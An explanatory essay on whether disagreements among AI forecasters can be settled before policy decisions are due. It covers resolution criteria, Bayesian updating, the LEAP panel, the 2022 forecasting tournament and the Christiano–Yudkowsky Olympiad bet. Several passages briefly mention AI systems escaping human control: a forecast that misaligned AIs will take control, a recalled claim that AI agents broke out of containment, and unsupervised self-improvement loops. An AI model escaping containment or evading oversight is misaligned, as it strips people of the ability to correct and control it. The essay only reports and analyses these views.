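# Can Expert Disagreements About AI Be Settled Before Decisions Are Due?

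## What the experts disagree about, and what would count as settling it

AI experts disagree widely about where the technology is heading. Some expect superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best human experts in every field, within a few years. Others expect decades of gradual change, like the change that followed electricity. Governments and companies have to decide now how strictly to regulate new AI models, how much safety work to demand of developers, and how to prepare workers who may lose their jobs. Evidence could eventually settle each of these disputes, but it may well arrive after the decisions are due.

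A small example introduces the terms. Ana and Ben will marry outdoors on Saturday 20 June. Ana puts the chance of rain at 60%, Ben at 20%. Each has made a *forecast*, a statement about a future event, here with a probability. To avoid arguing later about whether a drizzle was rain, they write down *resolution criteria*, the rules that say what counts as the event, who judges it and by when. They will count it as rain if the gauge at the village weather station collects at least one millimetre between noon and midnight. *Resolution* is the moment when someone can mark a forecast true or false by those rules, which here is midnight on the wedding day at the latest. They also agree that the chance of rain depends almost entirely on whether a storm now far out at sea turns inland. That is a *crux*, a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question. If they want a tent,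 the company needs ten days to deliver it. This delay between deciding on a measure and its taking effect is the *lead time*. It makes 10 June the *decision deadline*, the last date on which a choice can still affect the outcome. The weather service won't have useful information about the storm until about 14 June, so they must decide whether to order the tent about four days before they can get the evidence that would end their argument.

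### Four questions inside one debate

Arguments about "the future of AI" usually run together four questions that a person can answer separately.

One disagreement is over how fast AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do when tested, are growing. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The philosopher Dan Williams, who counts himself a moderate sceptic, reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that for certain software tasks the 50% time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024.

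Experts also disagree about whether AI will automate AI research. If AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, each generation could speed up the next, a loop called recursive self-improvement. If the loop is strong enough, it will lead to very fast progress, called an intelligence explosion. But the loop might be weak, because each improvement is harder to find than the last or because the work needs more chips and money.

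How fast the effects reach the economy is a separate question, because a capability in a laboratory changes nobody's job until firms adopt it. Finally, experts disagree about the likelihood of catastrophe, especially existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

The answers are only loosely linked. Someone can expect very fast capability growth but slow economic change, and one of the main camps holds almost exactly that view.

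### Where the camps stand

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and their colleagues hold the fastest view. Their scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and superintelligence following soon after. Their own central estimates were somewhat later than the scenario. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with their best-known critics published in Asterisk in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates (by which they think the event as likely as not) of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively for "strong AGI", AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top humans and can do virtually everything they can. In August 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, compared the scenario with events and found that reality was moving at roughly 70–90% of its pace. Kokotajlo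 told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control within a couple of years to misaligned AIs, systems whose aims differ from what people intended.

The critics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, also of April 2025. The word "normal" is misleading, since they compare AI to electricity. They hold that benefits and harms arise when people deploy a technology, and that deployment is slow for reasons outside the technology, which a cleverer model does not remove. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they apply this even to self-improving AI, which they do not expect to lead to superintelligence. They also think people can keep AI under control without first solving the problem of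 giving it the right aims, and that controlling it does not look especially hard.

Economists' views on AI vary. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates and other economists and AI researchers backed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warned that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time, and urged preparation. Four months later, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas published a more sceptical analysis, which the economics writer Noah Smith summarises in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which lowers the odds of an intelligence explosion. The two positions are compatible because *We Must Act Now* warns about what could happen, and people can prepare for an outcome they consider unlikely.

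Superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, have mostly made the more cautious predictions about AI. They tend to start from how often similar things have happened before, and in a large 2022 tournament they thought extinction caused by AI much less likely than the AI specialists did. Williams points out that this caution led them to underestimate progress in capabilities. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so in July 2025. Still, the specialists are not clearly better guides. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those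 questions covered climate, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found that opposing sides in debates about AI's existential risk and its effect on jobs differ mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs, rather than in what they want. The study used a group of language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show, into premises of five kinds: current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The method covers only what guests chose to argue in public, and their private motives may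 differ. But if the finding is roughly right, evidence could in principle bear on most of the disagreement.

Events can settle only some of the disagreements about AI and jobs. Koçak and colleagues compared the views of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and investor Ray Dalio and found that both expect AI to eliminate jobs. The two men disagree about whether the gains will be concentrated in a few hands and whether displaced workers will recover without help, and events can settle both questions. They also disagree about whether a transition that is good on average justifies government action, which employment statistics will not settle.

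### Three ways a dispute can end

A dispute ends most clearly when the predicted event happens or fails to happen, as with the Olympiad question. A prediction that something will happen by 2030 can be confirmed at any time before then, but it can't be proved wrong until the deadline passes.

This ending needs resolution criteria written beforehand, and much of the AI debate has lacked them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many colleagues said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Both have now happened. Aaronson complains of people who respond by naming a new test and denying that they ever held to the old one. A written test would not force anyone to change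 their mind, but it would let others see that the person had switched tests.

Even careful people leave terms undefined in their predictions. In the joint statement, both camps predicted that in early 2029 AIs would still be unable to "independently discover new science". Within a year, an OpenAI system had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours, and a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Whether the prediction has failed depends on whether mathematics counts as science and how much human help "independently" allows, and the statement specifies neither. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), part of a recurring survey, asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem, wording that covers a proof by a person and a machine together.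 Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better wording would be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. They argue that people may not know whether somebody has built it even after the fact.

The parties can also converge before the event, as evidence comes in. The standard account of how this should happen is Bayesian updating, in which a person starts with a prior belief and revises it after observing something. How far the belief should move depends on how much more likely the observation is if one view is true than if its rival is. A bulletin on 14 June showing the storm heading inland is far more likely if the wedding will get wet than if it will stay dry, so both Ana and Ben should raise their estimates of rain. A grey sky on 1 June is about as likely either way, so neither should change their estimate.

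Patel's change of mind shows the three steps in order. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Then he watched AI advance quickly in mathematics, and decided that AI research resembles mathematics in the ways that matter, chiefly that researchers can check their results. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he wrote that he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, saw the same results but was less persuaded. He told Patel two weeks later that the evidence does not yet justify high confidence in a self-feeding loop of AI research.

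Honest updating can move a forecast in either direction, and the *AI 2027* team has moved its forecasts both ways. Between April and November 2025, its members moved their median dates for strong AGI two to four years later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved a related estimate earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. That estimate was for the arrival of the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

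Convergence stalls when both sides predict the same observations. In July 2025, members of the two camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term points on which they strongly disagreed. Their views of the long run are wildly different, but to their surprise they found no such points. If both views predict the next three years about equally well, nobody will learn from those years which is right. Even where the two sides agree, they may be wrong, as the shared forecast about new science suggests.

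Sometimes the camps weigh the same evidence differently. The AI Futures Project now prefers to gauge how near the Automated Coder is by how much AI speeds up programmers. In September 2026, commenting on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research work AI carries out, Narayanan said it was a mistake to take them as a sign of an approaching explosion. He distinguishes between handing tasks to AI, automating the whole process, and making faster progress, and he expects people to remain the bottleneck in the work between the tasks. He and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives. Observing it would therefore shift their view, but that may happen very late for anyone who wanted to prepare.

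The last way a dispute can end is that the decision stops depending on it. Suppose the tent costs 1,000 euros and rain without it would cause 10,000 euros' worth of damage. Hiring the tent then makes sense if the chance of rain is above 10%. Ana's estimate of 60% and Ben's of 20% are both above that, so they can order the tent on 10 June even though they still disagree about the weather.

Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They also found common ground, agreeing that society needs a workable plan at either probability, though Patel had expected a debate. The joint statement's signatories go further and want specific measures: independent audits of advanced AI, stronger protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise inside governments, and no autonomous AI control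 over critical systems. Narayanan has since gone beyond that list. He considers a fully closed loop of self-improvement, with no human oversight, an important and workable target for regulation. He doubts that such a loop would produce superintelligence, but he would regulate it to keep people in control.

For someone with a decision to make, agreement on policy despite differing beliefs matters as much as resolution or convergence, because it is the only one of the three that does not require waiting. A minister can ask today whether a measure would still be worth taking if the other camp were right. Narayanan and Kapoor rank common ground in policy above agreement in belief. Asking this question also helps people choose which disputes to work on, since a dispute that changes no available choice can continue without harm.

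Disagreement about the probability of an intelligence explosion matters less for inexpensive measures. Audits and whistleblower laws cost little if the explosion never comes. Halting the development of advanced AI would cost a great deal, so whether the probability is 20% or 50% can determine whether a halt is justified. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

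## How long forecasts about AI take to resolve

Ana and Ben's argument about rain ends by midnight on the wedding day, because the gauge collects the rain as it falls and anyone can read it. Forecasts about AI take longer to resolve. After the event happens, people have to measure it, publish the measurement, and compare it with the resolution criteria. Each step can add months or years, and some questions are never resolved.

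### From the event to the verdict

A forecast about mathematics can be settled long after the event it predicts. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts how likely AI was to solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median answers in LEAP's report are 10%, 20% and 60%, respectively. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

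On 8 September 2026, more than fifteen months before the earliest of those dates, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved one of the problems in 88 hours. The agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, another model then took 17 hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People still had to confirm that the statement checked in Lean matched the original problem.

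So the event and its main test together took less than five days. The forecast will probably take years to resolve because of the criteria in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The question resolves "yes" if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, credibly reports that AI found a solution or substantially helped the people who found it. Otherwise, it resolves "no".

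In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that under the Clay Institute's rules, a problem counts as solved only if the solution appeared in a qualifying outlet at least two years earlier and mathematicians generally accept it. Mayland therefore put the chance for 2027 at 2%, although he gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median.

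Two years from September 2026 is September 2028, so the 2027 forecast will probably be recorded as a "no" even though the event happened in time. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved earlier, the institute's announcement came seven years after publication. A gap that long would run to 2033 and make the 2030 forecast a "no" as well. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, which gives it less reason to seek the journal publication that starts the two-year wait. On a more generous reading, the institute could satisfy LEAP's criteria by saying next month that it considers the problem solved, because they require reports of a solution and don't mention the award.

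How the 2027 question is read greatly affects the forecasters' accuracy scores. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). If the question resolves "no", the median expert's forecast of 10% scores 0.01. If it resolves "yes", the same forecast scores 0.81.

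The meaning of "substantially assist" is also open to dispute. LEAP would ask five mathematicians whether the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". OpenAI's agents relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that those two were the heroes of the story. From the start, panellists with high forecasts had tended to read the phrase broadly and those with low forecasts narrowly, so some of their apparent disagreement about AI was about wording.

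*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, has a stricter test than LEAP's. It requires the AI to be "operating independently" and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. In mid-2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together, so the same proof could pass LEAP's test and fail Metaculus'. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, which the writer Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) counts as a failure, but 5% would have been a good forecast if the question had depended on the Clay Institute's decision.

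A forecast may never resolve if the measure it depends on is dropped. Around the beginning of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people what AI would do by the end of that year. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' persuasion risk from "medium" to "high". The median forecast was 40%. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review of the results by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI dropped the whole category in April, so the question ended without an answer and the forecasts could not be scored.

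Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, cause fewer problems, but they still cause some. Epoch AI first put the year's best result on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, at 66.3%, and later corrected it to 72.6%. A forecast of the highest score by December also depends on which scores people obtain and publish. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research skills, the best available score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and covered only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten it if anyone had run them.

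LEAP's question about AI in science will take even more work to resolve. Forecasters predict what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine will be "AI-engaged" in 2030, as measured by the method of an earlier study. That study identified such papers with a list of keywords that is not public. If nobody has published a new version of the study by 31 January 2031, the Forecasting Research Institute will repeat it or commission someone to do so, and whoever does may have to reconstruct the list.

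People can also misread a question, and researchers can misreport the answers. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school lessons because too many panellists had misunderstood it. They also reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress, and someone who expects 23% to choose it may not think it has a 23% chance of being true. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers objected, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* shows.

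### An early "yes" and a late "no"

Even with perfect criteria, a forecast such as "AI will do X by 2030" can't be proved false until the deadline passes, though it can come true sooner. Years that pass without X still provide some evidence. Suppose that at the start of 2026 one forecaster gives X a 50% chance by the end of 2030, spread evenly at ten percentage points a year, and another gives it 5%, at one point a year. If X hasn't happened by the end of 2028, the first forecaster should discard the 30 points assigned to those three years. Of the 70 points left, 20 fall before the deadline, so the estimate should drop to about 29%. The second forecaster's estimate should drop to about 2%. Although neither forecast has been proved wrong, the gap between them has narrowed from 45 points to about 27.

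A forecast that gives only a median date is even harder to refute. The *AI 2027* authors gave three median dates for strong AGI, ranging from 2030 to 2035. If there is still no strong AGI in 2036, all three dates will have passed, but each author could fairly say that the forecast allowed for this, because a median leaves a 50% chance of a later date.

The lopsidedness also distorts any measure of forecasters' accuracy taken before the deadline. A question of the form "X by 2030" can resolve early only if the answer is "yes". Someone who checks in December 2026 will therefore see the events that came sooner than forecasters expected, but not yet the ones that will fail to happen by the deadline. Forecasts of a record score have the same problem, because a guess that is too low is proven wrong as soon as a model beats it, while one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the closing date.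 Nobody can compare the errors in both directions until that date has passed.

### What the 2022 tournament had settled by 2025

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers such a comparison for a small part of its questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of discussion between June and October 2022, with incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that made others more accurate. They made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

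By the time of the 2025 accuracy report, 38 of the 172 questions (22%) had resolved. The next group will resolve in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. One question in that group is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

Four of the resolved questions were about how well AI would score on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did better on all four than most participants expected, and superforecasters were further off than domain experts.

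| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The actual MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results were not independent, because the same burst of progress in AI models raised every score. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, but they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Early verdicts about AI generally share this weakness, since a dozen benchmarks may provide only one or two independent tests of a forecaster's view.

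The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, however. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year in 2024, and domain experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two very simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change method, but it did not beat the trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions suited the simple methods because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The result suggests that a forecast that departs from the trend needs a stated reason, but given this mix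 of questions, it does not show that a trend line would have predicted the AI scores.

Forecasts over a single year have done better. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. Participants were nearly as close on RE-Bench. They guessed too high on a programming test called SWE-Bench Verified (88%, against an actual 80.9%) and too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills (62%, against 82%). Their accuracy may also reflect who took part, as well as the short horizon, since most participants worked in or studied AI and half expected machines that could do every human job by 2030.

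The forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks, even over one year. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI attributes part of the error to the survey's starting figure, which used an OpenAI number that was already some months old.

### What LEAP asks, and what events have overtaken

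Unlike the 2022 tournament, which took a single snapshot, LEAP follows the same people over time and includes some questions that resolve quickly. Murphy and colleagues, who include Arvind Narayanan of *AI as Normal Technology*, plan monthly surveys of five or six questions for at least three years, repeating old questions from the second year to see who has changed their mind. The 339 experts in the first three surveys were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy. The earliest questions resolved at the end of 2025, and many of the others run to 2027, 2030 or 2040.

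Experts who answer an invitation may differ from those who ignore it. Leading AI laboratories employed 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues adjusted the weights to correct for this and several other differences, and the main results changed little.

About half the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from the width of each expert's own range. So even if every expert adopted the same central estimate, a policymaker who relied on them would still face much of the present uncertainty.

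Events overtook the Millennium Prize forecast about a year after the panel made it, whatever the Clay Institute eventually decides. The other early surprise came less than three weeks after the survey opened. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked about the time horizon at 80% success, which the research organisation METR measures on software tasks. The record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that more than seven months of the year remained.

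That result had already passed the public's median and nearly reached the other two medians. It is strong evidence that the panel's forecasts for 2026 were too low. It is weaker evidence about later years, because the record rises in jumps when somebody tests a new model, and a pause can follow a large jump. Experts gave AI an even chance of managing eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2030, and superforecasters gave it an even chance by 2028.

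LEAP's question about AGI is likely to take much longer to resolve. The panel defined AGI as a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than all but the top tenth of professionals, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when more than half of the panellists agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, assuming it happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

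The panel's headline date of 2050 is a conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that some other event happens. The experts gave AGI a 50% chance by 2050 on that assumption and gave the assumption itself an 80% chance, which together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Their conditional date for a 75% chance was 2065, which implies 60% by then. Without the assumption, the date by which AGI has an even chance therefore falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This range is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

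Some of LEAP's questions will never resolve. One asks how AI's impact by 2040 will rank on a ten-level scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and the Industrial Revolution at 9. Murphy and colleagues state in the criteria that the question is too subjective to settle, so researchers can only track how the answers change. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average level that experts expected rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters have moved closer to the experts, though no event has shown either group to be right.

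### Typical resolution times

How quickly a question resolves depends largely on who holds the data. AI companies and outside testers publish benchmark scores within days or weeks of a new model's release. Automation of AI research is harder to observe, because the work goes on inside a few companies. The AI Futures Project's definition of an "Automated Coder" depends on whether a company would rather give up its human engineers or its AI, a choice the company may never have to make. Forecasters therefore often ask about signs that outsiders can see. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes LEAP's survey on the subject, which included questions about technology companies' valuations and hiring.

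Official statistics arrive later but on a timetable. LEAP's employment question uses the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of jobs by occupation, which covers each May and is normally published the following spring. When the panel first answered in summer 2025, it saw figures for May 2024. US statisticians publish a first estimate of economic growth about a month after each quarter ends, then revise it for years. Those revisions can obscure a small change in the growth rate, but the first estimate would be enough to show an explosive one.

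Forecasts of catastrophe take much longer to resolve. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, the main question was the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. If the pessimists are right, there may be no survivors to record the outcome, and they can't be proved wrong within the lifetimes of most people now making decisions about AI.

| Type of question | Who supplies the evidence | Usual delay between event and verdict | When a forecast that it will happen can be proved wrong |
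|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score by 2030 | AI companies and outside testers | Days to weeks after someone runs the test | January 2031 |
| Automation of AI research by 2030 | AI companies, mostly from private data | Months or more; no verdict if companies disclose too little | 2031 at the earliest |
| Change in employment by 2030 | National statistics offices | Up to about a year | Spring 2031 for US jobs by occupation |
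| Economic growth by 2030 | National statistics offices | One to three months for a first figure, years for revisions | Early 2031 if the gap is large, later if it is small |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Nobody, in the worst case | None that would help a decision | 2101 |

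## How far one observation can move two disagreeing forecasters

Most important forecasts about AI won't resolve for years, so people who disagree have to learn what they can from events along the way. Simple arithmetic shows how much they should learn from each event, which is usually not much.

### Bayes' rule in odds

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A 60% chance is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. A 20% chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

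new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if one view is right than if another is. Suppose the weather bulletin on 14 June shows the storm turning inland, and such a bulletin is nine times as likely before a wet wedding as before a dry one. Ana's odds of rain rise from 1.5 (a 60% chance) to 13.5 (93%), and Ben's rise from 0.25 (20%) to 2.25 (69%). The bulletin cuts the gap between them from 40 percentage points to 24.

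Forecasts of catastrophe can start much further apart. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century at 0.12%, and a worried colleague puts it at 20%. Their odds are about 0.0012 and 0.25, so moving the sceptic to 20% takes evidence about 208 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Very few observations are that strong. Even if a real danger were certain to produce the observation, the sceptic would have to believe that a safe world had less than a 0.5% chance of producing it. Weaker evidence can add up, since eight observations that are each twice as likely if the danger is real are together 256 times as likely. But the observations have to be independent, and surprises about AI tend to arrive together, as the four benchmark results from the 2022 tournament did.

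Evidence can also make a disagreement look worse. An observation that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't raises the sceptic's probability from 0.12% to 1.2% and the colleague's from 20% to 71%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. The colleague's odds are still 208 times the sceptic's, because the observation multiplies both by ten. Two people who agree about what each observation means converge only once the evidence is strong enough to push both of their probabilities close to 0% or 100%.

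### What the Kokotajlo–Erdil dispute can teach by 2029

Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. They disagree mainly over what Patel's guests called a software-only singularity. In that scenario, AIs keep finding better ways to do AI research with a fixed stock of chips and data, until perhaps ten years of progress takes six months. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects today's weaknesses, such as models' need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

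An observer can use Bayes' rule to update their trust in forecasters as well as in forecasts. This example treats Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50% and assumes the observer trusts both men equally today.

| What happens | Probability on Kokotajlo's view | Probability on Erdil's view | Likelihood ratio | Observer's trust in Kokotajlo afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion before 2029 | 50% | 20% | 2.5 to 1 for Kokotajlo | 71% |
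| No explosion before 2029 | 50% | 80% | 1.6 to 1 for Erdil | 38% |
| No explosion in the first year (illustration) | 76% | 90.4% | 1.19 to 1 for Erdil | 46% |

So even the final outcome is weak evidence about which man understood the question better, because neither made a forecast that it could prove wrong. Erdil said "10-20%" in the debate, and at 10% an explosion would favour Kokotajlo by 5 to 1, which is stronger evidence but still far from decisive.

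The row for a quiet first year is an illustration that assumes both men spread their risk evenly over the 25 months from December 2026 to the end of 2028. After twelve months without an explosion, Kokotajlo would have used up 24 of his 50 percentage points and should drop to about 34%, while Erdil should drop from 20% to about 11.5%. But Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so a quiet first year should count more heavily against his forecast than the row shows. If he had put 40 of his 50 points into that year, a quiet one would cut his estimate to 17% and favour Erdil by 1.5 to 1.

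Some of the most striking events of 2027 may not show whether Erdil or Kokotajlo is right. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 should expect those things too, so seeing them would favour neither man. It would be more informative if AI took over AI research completely and progress then continued at its old pace, because Kokotajlo thinks research would more likely than not speed up a lot at that point, while Erdil doubts that the loop of AI improving AI would keep going.

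### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, had a well-known argument in 2021 about how AI progress would unfold, and looked for something to bet on. They chose whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, a period that has now ended. According to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

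If we take Christiano's forecast as exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%, a gold medal favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. No medal favours Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano expressed this in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit of credit from a gold medal, and Christiano an eighth of a bit from no medal.

Christiano also wrote down rough estimates in advance of how a gold medal might change his views. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump in what AI can do, from 30% to 50%. Those changes imply likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3, about the same size as the stakes. He would learn little from winning. If an event he gave an 8% chance would raise his 2040 estimate to 40%, its failure to happen should lower that estimate only from 25% to 23.7%, because the two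 possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the original 25%.

The medal came in the last year of the bet. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's announcement of 19 July 2025 that an experimental model had reached gold level. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google also reached gold level (*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*). In the comments on a Manifold prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had promised to concede if there was a credible public announcement about an AI built before 15 July 2025. He confirmed the result, and the market resolved on 9 December, nearly five months after the announcement.

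There is little sign that the medal itself changed either man's mind, and it was largely expected by the time it came. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that AI systems were already performing at about that level, and mentions that a Google model had solved a medium-hard problem from the 2025 US olympiad by May. Manifold's traders had pushed the probability above 80% in the months before the contest. The medal would have justified an update by a factor of two in 2022, but far less in July 2025, because Christiano could already have taken most of it into account.

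The bet was also a poor test of the theories behind it. One reader objected that trusting Yudkowsky twice as much after a win would be far too large an update, and Christiano largely agreed. He replied that neither man had thought carefully about the Olympiad, and that the bet compared a few hours of thinking on each side, while people want to know whose model of AI is right. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer than Christiano's, but both were well below those of other forecasters. Soon after the market opened, one trader bet the price down from 58% to 40%. By the same arithmetic, a forecast of 40% beats Yudkowsky's by 2.5 to 1 and Christiano's by 5 to 1.

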